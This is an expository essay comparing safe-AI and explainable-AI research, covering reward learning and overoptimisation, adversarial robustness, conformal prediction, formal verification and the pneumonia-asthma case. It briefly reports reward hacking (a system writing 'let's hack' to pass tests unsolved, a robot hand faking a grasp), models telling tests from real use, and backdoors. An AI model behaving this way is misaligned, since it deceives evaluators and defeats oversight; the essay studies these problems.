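# Safe AI and Explainable AI: Two Research Agendas for Reducing the Risks of Deployed Systems

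## The two research agendas and their vocabulary

Researchers in safe AI try to build machines that do what their designers intended, continue to do so in unfamiliar conditions, and allow someone to check that they do. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain to people why a machine produced a particular output. Explainable AI may be a means to safe AI, but people could understand a system and still be unable to keep it safe. Testing whether understanding is enough requires some vocabulary.

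### How a model becomes a black box

A programmer who writes ordinary software decides every step the computer will take. In machine learning, the programmer writes a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples. Researchers call the numbers parameters, or weights, and the finished program a model. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. One of the simplest models it could use multiplies an applicant's income, debts and number of missed payments by one weight each, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. Training starts with arbitrary weights and uses the records of past borrowers. It compares each predicted probability with what the borrower did, averages the errors into a single number called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ is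 the weights, L is the loss and η is a small step size, one round of training replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. After many rounds, the loss stops falling and training ends.

A neural network applies the same procedure to far more weights, arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before it, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an image model, the early layers might learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. The model learns these features during training, without anyone coding them by hand.

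A loan officer can look at three weights and see that missed payments count heavily. A large network is opaque because it has billions of weights, nobody assigned a meaning to any of them, and the effect of each depends on the values of the others. Engineers can print out every weight and every intermediate result, and in a sense the printout is a complete account of the decision. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, consider this case and dismiss it, because for all but trivial problems nobody could understand the printout. In this field, a black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even when they are free to look inside.

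A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that followed. To write, the network picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by having people judge its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Many recent models also write intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before answering.

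Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system around it. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. An analysis of safety also has to include the people and procedures around the software.

### Safe AI: specification, robustness and assurance

Engineers can build an aircraft and show that its chance of failure is extremely low, but nobody can yet do the same for a modern machine-learning model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives this gap as the reason the field of AI safety exists. Its introduction to the field uses three categories that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out in 2018. Specification means making a system's behaviour match its designers' intentions. Robustness means that the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar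 settings. CSET defines assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from an earlier DeepMind project, gives a precise test for telling specification problems from robustness problems. It introduces a set of small simulated worlds for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each world has a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores the behaviour the researchers actually want. When the two functions differ, an agent can earn full reward and still do the wrong thing, which is a specification problem. It is a robustness problem if the agent behaves badly even though the functions agree.

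Much of the content of these headings comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about accidents, where a designer has a certain task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence had led to needless speculation, and they picked five problems that researchers could study with the methods of the time. They illustrate each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

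| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the fault | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Specification |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision, so that it finds no mess | The objective has a loophole | Specification |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, since it can rarely ask the owners | People can judge the outcome, but too expensively to do it often | Specification, shading into assurance |
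| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop | Learning itself involves risky trials | Robustness |
| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The place of use differs from the place of training | Robustness |

The vase example shows why specification is hard, even though it looks like the easiest of these to fix. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase but cannot list everything else in an office that a robot might damage. A general penalty on change seems better. Amodei and colleagues consider a penalty that grows with the distance between the room's present and initial states, but they point out that a robot trained this way would resist every change, including those that other people make. Designers can instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing.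 This baseline works poorly if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing could mean dropping it.

Reward hacking has since occurred outside thought experiments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that searched for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

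No row of the table fits squarely under assurance, because the 2016 list is more about how a system goes wrong than about how anyone would find out. Later surveys cover more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates the robot examples and then cites a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that adds monitoring and the effects of AI on wider systems. If explanation helps with safety, it presumably helps most with detecting failures.

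### Explainable AI: from MYCIN to DARPA

Researchers were concerned with explanation well before neural networks became dominant. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University wrote MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on serious bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. It used several hundred if-then rules that the team had drawn from specialists. In a typical rule, a bacterium's staining, shape and ability to grow without oxygen counted as evidence, of a stated strength, that it belonged to a certain group. MYCIN started with a question, such as which organism was present, and worked backwards to the rules that could settle it and then to the facts those rules required. When it requested a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted the request, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. Producing these explanations took little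 extra work because MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying the same rules it displayed.

They also had a limit, which William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, described in the early 1980s. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug discolours growing teeth. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason, which was not recorded in the program. Gunning and Aha make a similar criticism of early rule-based AI in general in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). They write that a summary of a system's inner workings did not give users the understanding they needed, and that the systems were too brittle for the real world. Models that learn from data replaced them because they performed better, but these models did not provide a readable trace.

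The programme that Gunning and Aha describe was the largest organised attempt of its time to recover something like the trace. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated it in 2015, began the research in 2017 and closed it in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Its 2016 call for proposals asked for models and explanation techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because the trust must be appropriate, an explanation that makes a user trust a bad system more works against the goal. Gunning and Aha's working definition of an explainable system is one that can give a user its rationale, characterise its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future, which is considerably more than MYCIN's WHY provided.

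Eleven teams developed techniques, along three lines:

- *Interpretable models* replace the black box with a kind of model that has a readable structure. A Bayesian rule list, for example, learns a short sequence of if-then statements from data.
- *Deep explanation* keeps the neural network and modifies it, so that it learns features people can recognise or contains a part that generates explanations. One idea was to borrow from automatic image captioning and train a separate network to put reasons into words.
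- *Model induction* leaves the original model untouched. Researchers feed it many inputs, record the outputs and infer a simpler model that approximates its behaviour.

This range of strategies reflected Gunning and Aha's view that performance and explainability are inherently in tension. They saw deep learning as often the most accurate and least explainable technique, with decision trees at the other extreme. They label their graph of this trade-off "notional", and it plots no measurements, so it is best read as an expectation of the time.

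The intended audience was the person who has to act on an output. Gunning and Aha mention an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to investigate a flagged activity, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to know when to rely on it. Turek's DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, adds developers, who use explanations to refine a system, and regulators, who want to see that its decisions meet the rules. One explanation may not serve all of them, because a developer looking for a fault wants detail that would overwhelm an operator.

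### Four pairs of terms

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, while an explanation is an account that someone receives. If the bank replaced its model with a two-question decision tree, the tree might refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income, refuse any remaining applicant who missed a payment in the past two years, and accept the rest. This model would be highly interpretable, because a clerk could work out by hand what it would do with any applicant. A letter telling one applicant that her debts were too high is an explanation. The bank could send the same letter whatever model it used, though the letter might not be true.

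Authors do not distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability" consistently. Gunning and Aha use "explainable" for the whole effort and treat interpretable models as one strategy within it. Song and colleagues instead use "interpretability" as the general term and limit "explainability" to methods that trace a model's behaviour to features of its input. Sheh and Monteath quote a third usage, in which an interpretation translates an abstract concept into terms a human can understand and an explanation is the set of features that contributed to a decision. They reject that definition of explanation as too narrow. A claim that "explainability fails" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

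The bank's letter is a *local* explanation because it covers a single decision. A *global* explanation would describe how the model treats debts and missed payments across all applicants. Treating a local explanation as global can mislead people, because an approximation that fits one applicant and others like her may be wrong elsewhere. Sheh and Monteath note that, in general, the only way to find out where it fails is to probe the model on those other cases.

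The two-question tree's explanation is *built in*, because the path an applicant takes through the tree is the decision. With a neural network, somebody usually has to compute an explanation afterwards, which makes it *post hoc*. A common example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that counted most towards a classification. Sheh and Monteath describe a continuum between the two. Some methods draw on a network's internal activity and so get closer to the decision than an outside observer could, but they are not guaranteed to capture the operations that produced it.

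The last pair matters most for safety. A *faithful* explanation matches the computation that produced the output, and a *plausible* one convinces people. Suppose the bank has gone back to a neural network that relies on postcode, and that poor postcodes and low incomes nearly always went together among past applicants. "Your income is too low" would then fit almost every past refusal and seem reasonable to most readers, but it would not explain why the network refused a well-paid applicant from a poor district. Sheh and Monteath generalise the point by analogy to curve-fitting: infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many functions pass through a single point, but only one matches the underlying process. The person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is faithful or merely plausible.

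They suggest that when a service robot does something surprising, a plausible explanation that its user will accept may do more good than the true one. Investigating an accident or checking compliance with the law, however, requires the true reason.

This makes explanations hard to evaluate. Gunning and Aha hold that automatic scores are not enough and that explanations must be tested on people, by measuring how satisfied they are, how accurately they understand the system, how well they perform a task and whether they trust the system appropriately. Satisfaction does not distinguish a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible. Asking users to predict the system's next decision is a better test, but only if it includes cases where the faithful and plausible explanations lead to different predictions. The income explanation, for example, would pass a test that used only the bank's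 past applicants.

### Where the agendas come apart

A system can be entirely readable and still be unsafe. On the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning, and an engineer could state its logic in a sentence. But it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, wrong sensor readings caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died in the two crashes. The readable logic made the flaw easier to find for anyone who considered what would happen if the sensor failed, but it did not ensure that anyone would consider this. It also did not help pilots before the first crash, because Boeing had not told them about MCAS.

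AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is close to the opposite case. Nobody can follow in useful detail how it gets from a protein's chemical sequence to a shape. Yet in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest whose organisers check predictions against unpublished laboratory results, its median error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. It also attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction. Biologists who use it rely on that record, although the record covers proteins broadly like those in the contest, and a wrong prediction usually leads to a wasted experiment rather than a death. Song and colleagues argue that AlphaFold, though very capable in one narrow domain, is easy to control because it has no autonomy or generality.

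Recent statements of the safety agenda allow for both kinds of case. Song and colleagues wrote theirs for an April 2025 conference in Singapore that had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They divide technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. They place interpretability under development, in the part on verification, which means checking whether a finished system meets its specification. Interpretability is one of several sources of evidence for this, along with robustness testing and formal proof. It includes studying a network's internal mechanisms, tracing outputs to inputs or training examples, and examining whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer. Song and colleagues write that current explainability tools are "often unreliable". One open research problem they list is how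 to make the study of internal mechanisms scale and outperform methods that treat the model as a black box.

CSET's definition of assurance requires human understanding, so an opaque system fails by definition. Song and colleagues define assurance more broadly, as the process of determining whether a system performs as intended. Understanding can contribute to that, and so can a long run of tests. Under this definition, AlphaFold might pass, and whether explanation is worthwhile becomes an empirical question.

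Bengio and colleagues take a similarly practical approach, listing fourteen example methods for analysing and evaluating the risks of general-purpose AI. These include audits, benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use). Interpretability is not listed separately. Chain-of-thought monitoring appears elsewhere, alongside content filters and adversarial training, as a technical way to reduce risk. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which weakens purely behavioural evidence because a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Good test results may therefore be a weaker guide to how a language model will behave in use, a concern that does not arise with a protein predictor.

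## Making systems safer without explaining them

Most methods for making a model safer treat it as a function from inputs to outputs. Engineers train it towards behaviour that people approve of, limit how much a small change in input can alter its answer, flag inputs it was not built for, test it, and occasionally prove that it has a given property. None of this requires knowing why the model gave a particular answer. The claim that explanation makes systems safer therefore needs evidence that it catches or prevents something these methods miss.

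### Learning a goal from people's choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, start from goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. It is unclear how to express "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings, yet a person who watches two attempts can usually tell which is better. Their method turns such judgements into an objective through three processes that run side by side:

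1. *Comparison.* The agent acts, and the software selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
2. *Reward model.* A second neural network learns to score behaviour. If clip A scores a in total and clip B scores b, the network's predicted probability that the person prefers A is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.
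3. *Optimisation.* Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to collect as much predicted reward as possible.

The reward model is needed because an agent may require thousands of hours of practice, more than people can watch. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1 per cent of their agents' interactions with their environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

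Developers of language models apply the same procedure to pairs of answers, with one addition. They usually train the reward model on answers like those the starting model writes, so its scores are less reliable for anything else, and they penalise the new model for drifting away. If π₀ is the starting model, π the model in training, r̂ the learned reward and λ the weight of the penalty, training maximises the average of

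r̂(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

over prompts x and the answers y that π now writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A model that always gives one particular answer, where the starting model gave it one time in a hundred, has drifted by log 100, or about 4.6.

A model can still satisfy a learned reward in ways nobody intended. Sometimes this happens because the human judges can only reward what they see. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. The reward model also makes its own mistakes, and optimizing for the highest score partly selects for behavior that the reward model overrates.

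*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against these smaller models. The gold score rose at first but fell with enough optimisation. In that set-up, the drift penalty could limit how far a language model drifted, but for a given amount of drift it raised the smaller reward model's score without measurably improving the gold score.

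Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods. The curve R(d) = d(α − β log d) fitted the results well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for a given set-up. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and at e times that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Answer length was one feature that the models over-learned, but correcting for it did not solve the problem.

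More comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true gain that grows with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted drift. Intuitively, M comparisons can identify good candidates only among the answers they cover, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves with √(log n). If drift is not the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The judge was again a model, with 70 billion parameters, so the experiments do not measure the errors that human judges make.

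### Small changes chosen by an attacker

A model with a good objective may still fail on an input that someone designed to fool it. Given a photograph that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find a change to the pixels, too small for people to notice, that produces a wrong answer. Adversarial training puts such inputs into the training set. For each example x with correct label y, the training program searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most, usually by stepping uphill along the gradient, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example. In symbols, it seeks the weights θ that minimise the average of

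max L(θ; x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest change the attacker may make.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call this the most successful of the defences that have no proof of robustness. But when an attack fails, nobody can tell whether the model is robust or the attack was weak, and stronger attacks have broken many defences that once looked sound. Cohen and colleagues instead work on a method with a guarantee.

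Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier f. To classify an image x, the program adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often. Suppose f chooses class A on noisy copies with probability p_A, and no other class with probability above p_B. Then g returns A for every image within a distance R of x, where

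R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, about 0.64.

The proof is short for two classes. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the noisy copies move with it, and A may lose votes. Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier for which A would lose the most votes while still having its observed share at x. That classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and after the move it still chooses A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves A with at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or 75 per cent, of the votes. At 0.64 the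 guaranteed share falls to one half and the guarantee ends. The proof requires no assumptions about how f works, so it applies to a network of any size.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the certified radius is too large. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. They tested 500 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of these images that g classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one listed.

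| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise buys a larger radius and costs ordinary accuracy, because it also hides the content of the image.

The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same near x, so a wrong answer can also be certified as stable. It also covers only changes that are small by this one measure of distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives a change of length √150,528/255, or about 1.5. That is more than twice a radius of 0.64, and rotating the image can move it further still. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) criticises the field's concentration on small perturbations because a malicious program does not have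 to resemble a harmless one to get past a detector.

Researchers later combined smoothing with adversarial training to certify larger radii, and used other kinds of noise to cover regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). Certification still lagged behind the systems that needed it in 2025, when *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting backed by the US National Science Foundation, listed methods that keep pace with learning-based systems as a research goal. Language is a difficult case because a small edit, such as adding the word "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

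### Knowing when not to answer

A classifier for chest X-rays will return a diagnosis for a photograph of a bicycle, because its output probabilities have to add up to one. Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how unusual it is and sends those above a threshold to a person. The simplest score uses the model's own highest class probability, on the assumption that the model will be less sure about strange inputs. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal activity lies from its activity on the training data. (Probes, which learn to detect a named property in that activity, are a separate technique.)

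Models are often confident about inputs they cannot handle, which makes a simple confidence score less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that anomaly detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag even random noise if it was of a new kind. They attributed this to the features that networks learn, which do not work well for unfamiliar anomalies.

False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose one input in a thousand is out of place, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. In a thousand inputs, it will raise about fifty false alarms and one real one. Operators may then stop checking the alarms, which Hendrycks and colleagues call alarm fatigue.

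Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, expresses uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the right one at a rate the user chooses. Suppose a hospital wants 90 per cent coverage from its X-ray model and has 999 labelled cases that were not used in training. For each case, the hospital computes a score, one minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900.

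If that threshold is 0.8, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if the model gives pneumonia 0.55, heart failure 0.30 and everything else less than 0.2, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The hospital can let the system answer alone when the set contains exactly one diagnosis and have it call a doctor otherwise.

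The guarantee needs no assumption about the model. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking (ties aside). It falls within the first 900 places with probability 0.9, in which case her set contains the true diagnosis. A bad model still gets 90 per cent coverage, but its sets are large and of little use.

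This argument's only premise fails under distribution shift. For example, if 90 per cent of the hospital's patients have ordinary scans, with 94 per cent coverage, and the other 10 per cent have scans from an old portable machine, with 54 per cent coverage, overall coverage is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90 per cent. This meets the target, but patients scanned on the old machine are already getting a much worse service. If the hospital then opens a ward where half the scans come from the old machine, coverage there is 74 per cent. The model and the threshold have not changed, and the procedure gives no warning.

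Statisticians can correct some of this by reweighting the calibration cases, if they know how the mix of patients has changed, or by adjusting the threshold as confirmed diagnoses arrive. Both methods need information that a hospital may not have until after the errors have occurred.

### Testing a finished system

Behavioural evaluation is the most widely applicable of these methods because it requires only the ability to run the system and score what it does. It includes benchmarks, trials in simulation and red-teaming, and it remains possible with larger networks. But it covers only the cases that somebody tried. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which may be tilted, half-hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. A car should ignore some of these signs.

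*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail over several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Testers who find no failures may simply have looked in the wrong places. In the extreme case, an attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger activates, and make it cryptographically hard to find without the trigger.

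A long run of successful operation supports a numerical estimate of a system's failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of completing the first million without a failure. The test supports 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about three per million miles, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by the same method would take about three billion hours without a failure.

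The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the million miles would then no longer describe the situation. Tests that stand in for physical trials have a similar weakness. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), studies of generated robot programs show that inspecting the code, or only checking that it runs, overstates how often the robot does the right thing physically. Bengio and colleagues warned that a language model may be able to tell a test from real use, in which case the test conditions may change the behaviour that evaluators want to measure.

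### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification is meant to cover every input in a range at once. Many networks use units that output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Once an engineer fixes which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm can decide whether any input in the range violates a stated property. The difficulty is that 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

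Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids examining combinations that can never occur. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019) describes its use on networks for a prototype drone collision-avoidance system, each with eight layers and 300 units. Earlier tools could handle networks of perhaps 20 units. In one scenario, an intruder approaches from the left and the network should advise a strong right turn. Reluplex proved in an hour and a half that the network always does. In a more complicated scenario, an 11-hour search found a case where the network gave the wrong advice, without needing to explain why. The researchers later corrected the error in a different network.

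Other tools gain speed by giving up completeness. They compute ranges of possible values layer by layer. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes max(0, 2a − b) must produce a value between 0 and 2. If the final range is safe, so is the network. However, the ranges tend to widen with each layer, so a tool may fail to certify a network that is safe. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods had not handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations (values that units compute), and that even networks of that size had to be trained in ways that limited what they could learn. The NSF workshop report still found "serious scalability challenges" in 2025.

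It also notes that many important properties have no formula, a problem that faster computers will not solve. An engineer can write "advise a right turn if the intruder is on the left" as inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs, but nobody can do that for "do not give harmful advice".

Recent work on agents built from language models mostly checks the agent's plans and leaves the network alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies of this approach. Commonly, a language model translates a rule from English into formal logic, and a conventional program then checks each plan against it. The translations are usually well-formed but often wrong in meaning, so a proof may show only that a plan satisfies the wrong rule. Runtime monitoring, which intercepts actions as the agent takes them, is the only method in the survey with demonstrated use in production, and it looks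 only a step or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked most of the unsafe actions, but the agents did not reliably go on to complete their tasks safely. Requirements for robots are easier to specify. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites speed limits and geofences (boundaries that a machine may not cross) as requirements that are small and stable enough to specify well.

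### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from the network to its effects on the world. In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action, including how uncertain that is. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the specification is met, or a checkable bound on the probability of a violation. For an AI system managing a power grid, the specification might require that the chance of a blackout in the next hour stay below one in a million. The verifier would check each proposed action against a model of the grid, and a simpler controller would take over whenever no proof was available.

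The AI that proposes the actions can remain a black box, because the guarantee covers what it does. But Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be interpretable, since somebody has to judge whether it is right. Their scheme therefore still requires people to understand the world model, even if they don't understand the AI.

Whether a proof holds in reality depends on how accurate the world model is. In the simplest case, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

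*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from 2024, argues that adequate world models are out of reach for the threats that matter most. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the landing would succeed. Biological systems are harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful would, according to the essay, require simulating a human body for years. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same argument and estimates that such formal guarantees would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

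One reader commented under the essay that the proposals ask for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This seems right, and it makes part of the programme defensible but not its broadest ambitions, because a list does not cover a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about complexity. They answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate prediction is possible. The first answer is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them true. The second is insufficient because an AI might predict well by means that no human could audit. For human behaviour, they concede that accuracy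 and interpretability may conflict. They suggest having the verifier check a set of possible behaviours without predicting which one will occur. This approach is sound but could rule out many useful actions.

The largest practical attempt has since narrowed its aims. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that it would stop funding specialised AI systems for the programme because general-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for those systems into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified gatekeepers,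 but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

The programme focuses first on cybersecurity, where the thing to verify is software and AI systems can write both the code and the proof. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a related approach that extracts what a network has learned into verified code, which might work for steering a rocket but probably not for recognising a familiar face. Ammann accepts that it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She proposes instead to train a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. As machines take over the search for proofs, she writes, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to read and understand.

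## The argument that explanation reduces risk

Tests, certificates and monitors all leave gaps, and supporters of explainable AI hold that explanation can fill some of them. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Some dangerous faults do not show in a system's test scores.
2. An explanation can reveal such a fault faithfully.
3. The person who reads the explanation can recognise the fault.
4. That person can act before the fault does harm.
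5. The reduction in risk is larger than the same effort would buy through testing or other safeguards.

Without the last premise, the argument shows only that explanation sometimes prevents harm, which is not enough for a hospital deciding how to spend a fixed safety budget. The benefit also shrinks at each step between explanation and action. Suppose that explanations reveal 60 per cent of the faults that tests miss, readers recognise half of those, and they act in time on 80 per cent of the faults they recognise. Explanation then stops only 24 per cent of the faults that tests miss (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). Any harm that explanations cause, for instance by making a wrong answer more convincing, reduces the benefit further.

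### The pneumonia study

The best evidence of hidden faults comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

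Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the bank's simple loan model, scored 0.77. On another, the networks led by about 0.02.

The team also tried a less accurate method that learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was medically absurd but matched the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

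The team inferred that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, since they had trained on the same records, but nobody found it inside them. The team could have deleted the asthma field or retrained the networks without asthmatic patients, among other repairs, but they could not tell what else might need repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive care that made them look safe to send home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

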